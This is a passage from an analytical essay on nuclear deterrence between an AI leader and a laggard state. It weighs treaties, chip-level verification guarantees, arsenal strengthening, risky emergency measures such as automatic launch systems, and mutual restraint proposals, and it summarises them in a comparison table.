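A treaty could limit the equipment that a disarming strike would need. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did this for missile defence. A 1974 amendment limited the United States and the Soviet Union to one defended site each, with up to 100 interceptors, and each country could check the other's compliance by satellite. The treaty allowed either country to leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002. Building a national missile shield would have taken far longer than six months, so Russia had plenty of warning. It would have less warning if AI greatly sped up construction.

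A similar treaty today could limit interceptors in orbit, which other countries can count. Radar satellites would be harder to limit, because governments and companies also use them to watch ships, crops and floods. Other countries couldn't detect software that picks out missile trucks in the satellites' images. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China are both likely to misjudge each other's AI progress, either by missing an important advance or by mistaking normal work for a threat. The second mistake could lead a laggard to attack a leader that was keeping its promise.

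*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a security processor to AI chips. The processor could report what a chip had been used for and block forbidden computations. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most participating countries, so the leader could not suddenly cancel them on its own. The leader could still make chips without the processor, but its rivals would have time to react.

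Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the processors. If they thoroughly tested one in every 1,000, chosen at random, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. But the technology may take several years to develop, which would be too late if AI progress took only months.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees a leader could give. A sovereignty guarantee would protect the laggard's deterrent but let the leader pull ahead in everything else. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep the leader from getting too far ahead in AI, for example by capping its computing power, making it share its best models or giving its rivals a veto over larger training projects.

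The leader would much rather guarantee its rival's sovereignty than accept limits on AI, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its AI. The laggard might not accept such a guarantee, because a treaty can ban the threats people foresee, but ruling out unforeseen ones would mean monitoring the leader's entire research system. By the time a new threat appeared, the laggard might be too weak to bargain over it, so it has a reason to demand limits on AI while it still has military and economic leverage.

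Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. This would help a leader reassure its rival, but it could also help a leader make its threats more believable.

### Letting the laggard strengthen its arsenal

The leader could instead help the laggard protect its nuclear weapons, or at least not interfere. The United States could tell China that it accepted mutual vulnerability, stay out of the waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol, and not respond to new Chinese silos with more warheads. China would then rely mostly on silos and submarines it could inspect itself, and these would remain even if a later American president regretted the policy.

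A laggard would find direct help harder to accept. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share milking machines. A laggard would also have reason to refuse equipment designed by a superior AI, because its own engineers might be unable to find a hidden flaw.

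The leader would give up some of its ability to limit damage to its own cities if war happened anyway. Larger arsenals can also alarm other countries. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia all want to upgrade their forces to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Each could mistake the others' upgrades for an attempt to gain an advantage.

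### What the laggard can do without trusting anyone

A laggard can try to protect its deterrent without the leader's agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect a nuclear power that feared disarmament to make its forces harder to destroy and, if frightened enough, to take much riskier steps. It could delegate launch authority, or build a system that launched its missiles automatically unless someone sent a coded signal at regular intervals.

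The automatic system would threaten everyone, including its owner. If it launched whenever a daily signal failed to arrive, and the chance of the signal failing by mistake was one in 100,000 each day, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over 30 years would be about 10 per cent.

Goldstein and Salib's most extreme example is a state that hides a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threatens to cause a nuclear winter by exploding it there. No missile shield could prevent this, because the weapons would explode where they were stored. But most predictions of nuclear winter depend on smoke from burning cities, and explosions in a remote place would probably produce much less smoke. The threat might also be hard to believe, because a state that carried it out would suffer along with its enemy.

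Decoys and better concealment are much safer, but many of these measures take time. A government can delegate launch authority in a day and scatter its trucks within hours, but building a submarine takes years. Pimpale expects countries with weaker AI to struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. If AI progress took only months, a laggard might have little to rely on besides its existing forces and the most dangerous emergency measures.

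The leader's promise could be useful even if the laggard did not expect it to last. If the laggard believed the promise for two or three years, it would have time to build safer forces, after which it would no longer need the promise. The leader would also benefit, because it would be less likely to face an automatic launch system.

### Restraint and resilience in place of threats

Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China should formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. He offers this as an alternative to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence by sabotage. He thinks their theory gets the Cold War backwards, because each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace, not a constant threat to strike first.

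Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He would add better intelligence about rival programs, continued investment in AI to avoid falling far behind, and protection for computer networks, infrastructure and the AI industry. He also calls for restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that China would not expect the United States to subjugate it. Without that reassurance, the lagging country would be giving up sabotage while still fearing for its arsenal.

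He thinks this fear is exaggerated, because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. His plan depends heavily on this forecast, because a state that fell far behind in a few months could not catch up in time through investment.

Root's models show why a bare promise not to sabotage might fail. In the simplest one, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible strengthens the temptation to sabotage.

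Under Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. It would not need an agreement or try to slow anyone's progress. These preparations could help the United States survive a surprise without rushing into a war, but they would reassure China only if they did not threaten its nuclear forces. Better protection for American command networks would pose little threat, but thousands of new interceptors would look like preparation for a first strike.

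| Remedy | What the laggard could observe | What the leader gives up | How fast the leader could reverse it | If AI progress takes months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, officials and AI instructions | Public rules, but not secret models | Some freedom of action | Days for policies, longer for laws | Quick to adopt but weak |
| Deposits, shields and automatic penalties | Deposited chips, but not hidden weapons | Some control over its own forces | Quickly, by force or by building unlocked weapons | Mostly too slow |
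| Limits on interceptors and sensors | Satellites and interceptors, but not software | Missile defence and some surveillance | Months to years | Useful only against known threats |
| Letting the laggard strengthen its arsenal | Its own forces | Some protection if war comes | It could resume opposition at once, but not remove the new forces | Helps with decoys and dispersal |
| Goldstein and Salib's emergency measures | Its own forces and procedures | Nothing by choice, but it faces more accidents | It cannot reverse them | Some are quick but very dangerous |
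| Mutual restraint and resilience | Promises and some defences | The option of sabotage | Promises at once, defences slowly | Weak, because it assumes gradual change |
| Rideout | Some backup sites and defences | Money and perhaps some speed | Slowly | Helps the leader if it starts early |

### The price of a secure rival

If the leader leaves its rival able to retaliate, it cannot force the rival to give up anything the rival would risk nuclear war to keep. For instance, the leader could not safely bomb the rival's data centres, even if it thought the AI being trained there was dangerous to everyone.

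The leader could still gain a great deal if it left its rival's deterrent intact, which makes restraint less of a sacrifice. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons protect a country's own territory much better than its influence abroad. If the United States lost the AI race but kept its arsenal, it could probably still deter an invasion, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A country with AGI might win one proxy war after another without threatening its rival's survival.

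In the earlier figures, the leader would accept at most a 4.5 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep its lead. If dominating its rival were worth about as much to the leader as keeping that lead, it would do better to leave the rival's deterrent alone whenever trying to remove it carried a greater risk. The risk could easily be that high, because the rival would probably notice some of the preparations while it still had its weapons.

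Patell and Guest cite a partial precedent from the Cold War. The United States at times designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though other forces might have given it a better chance of winning a nuclear war. But it also kept tracking Soviet submarines and making its missiles more accurate, so Soviet leaders had reason to doubt how far this restraint would go.
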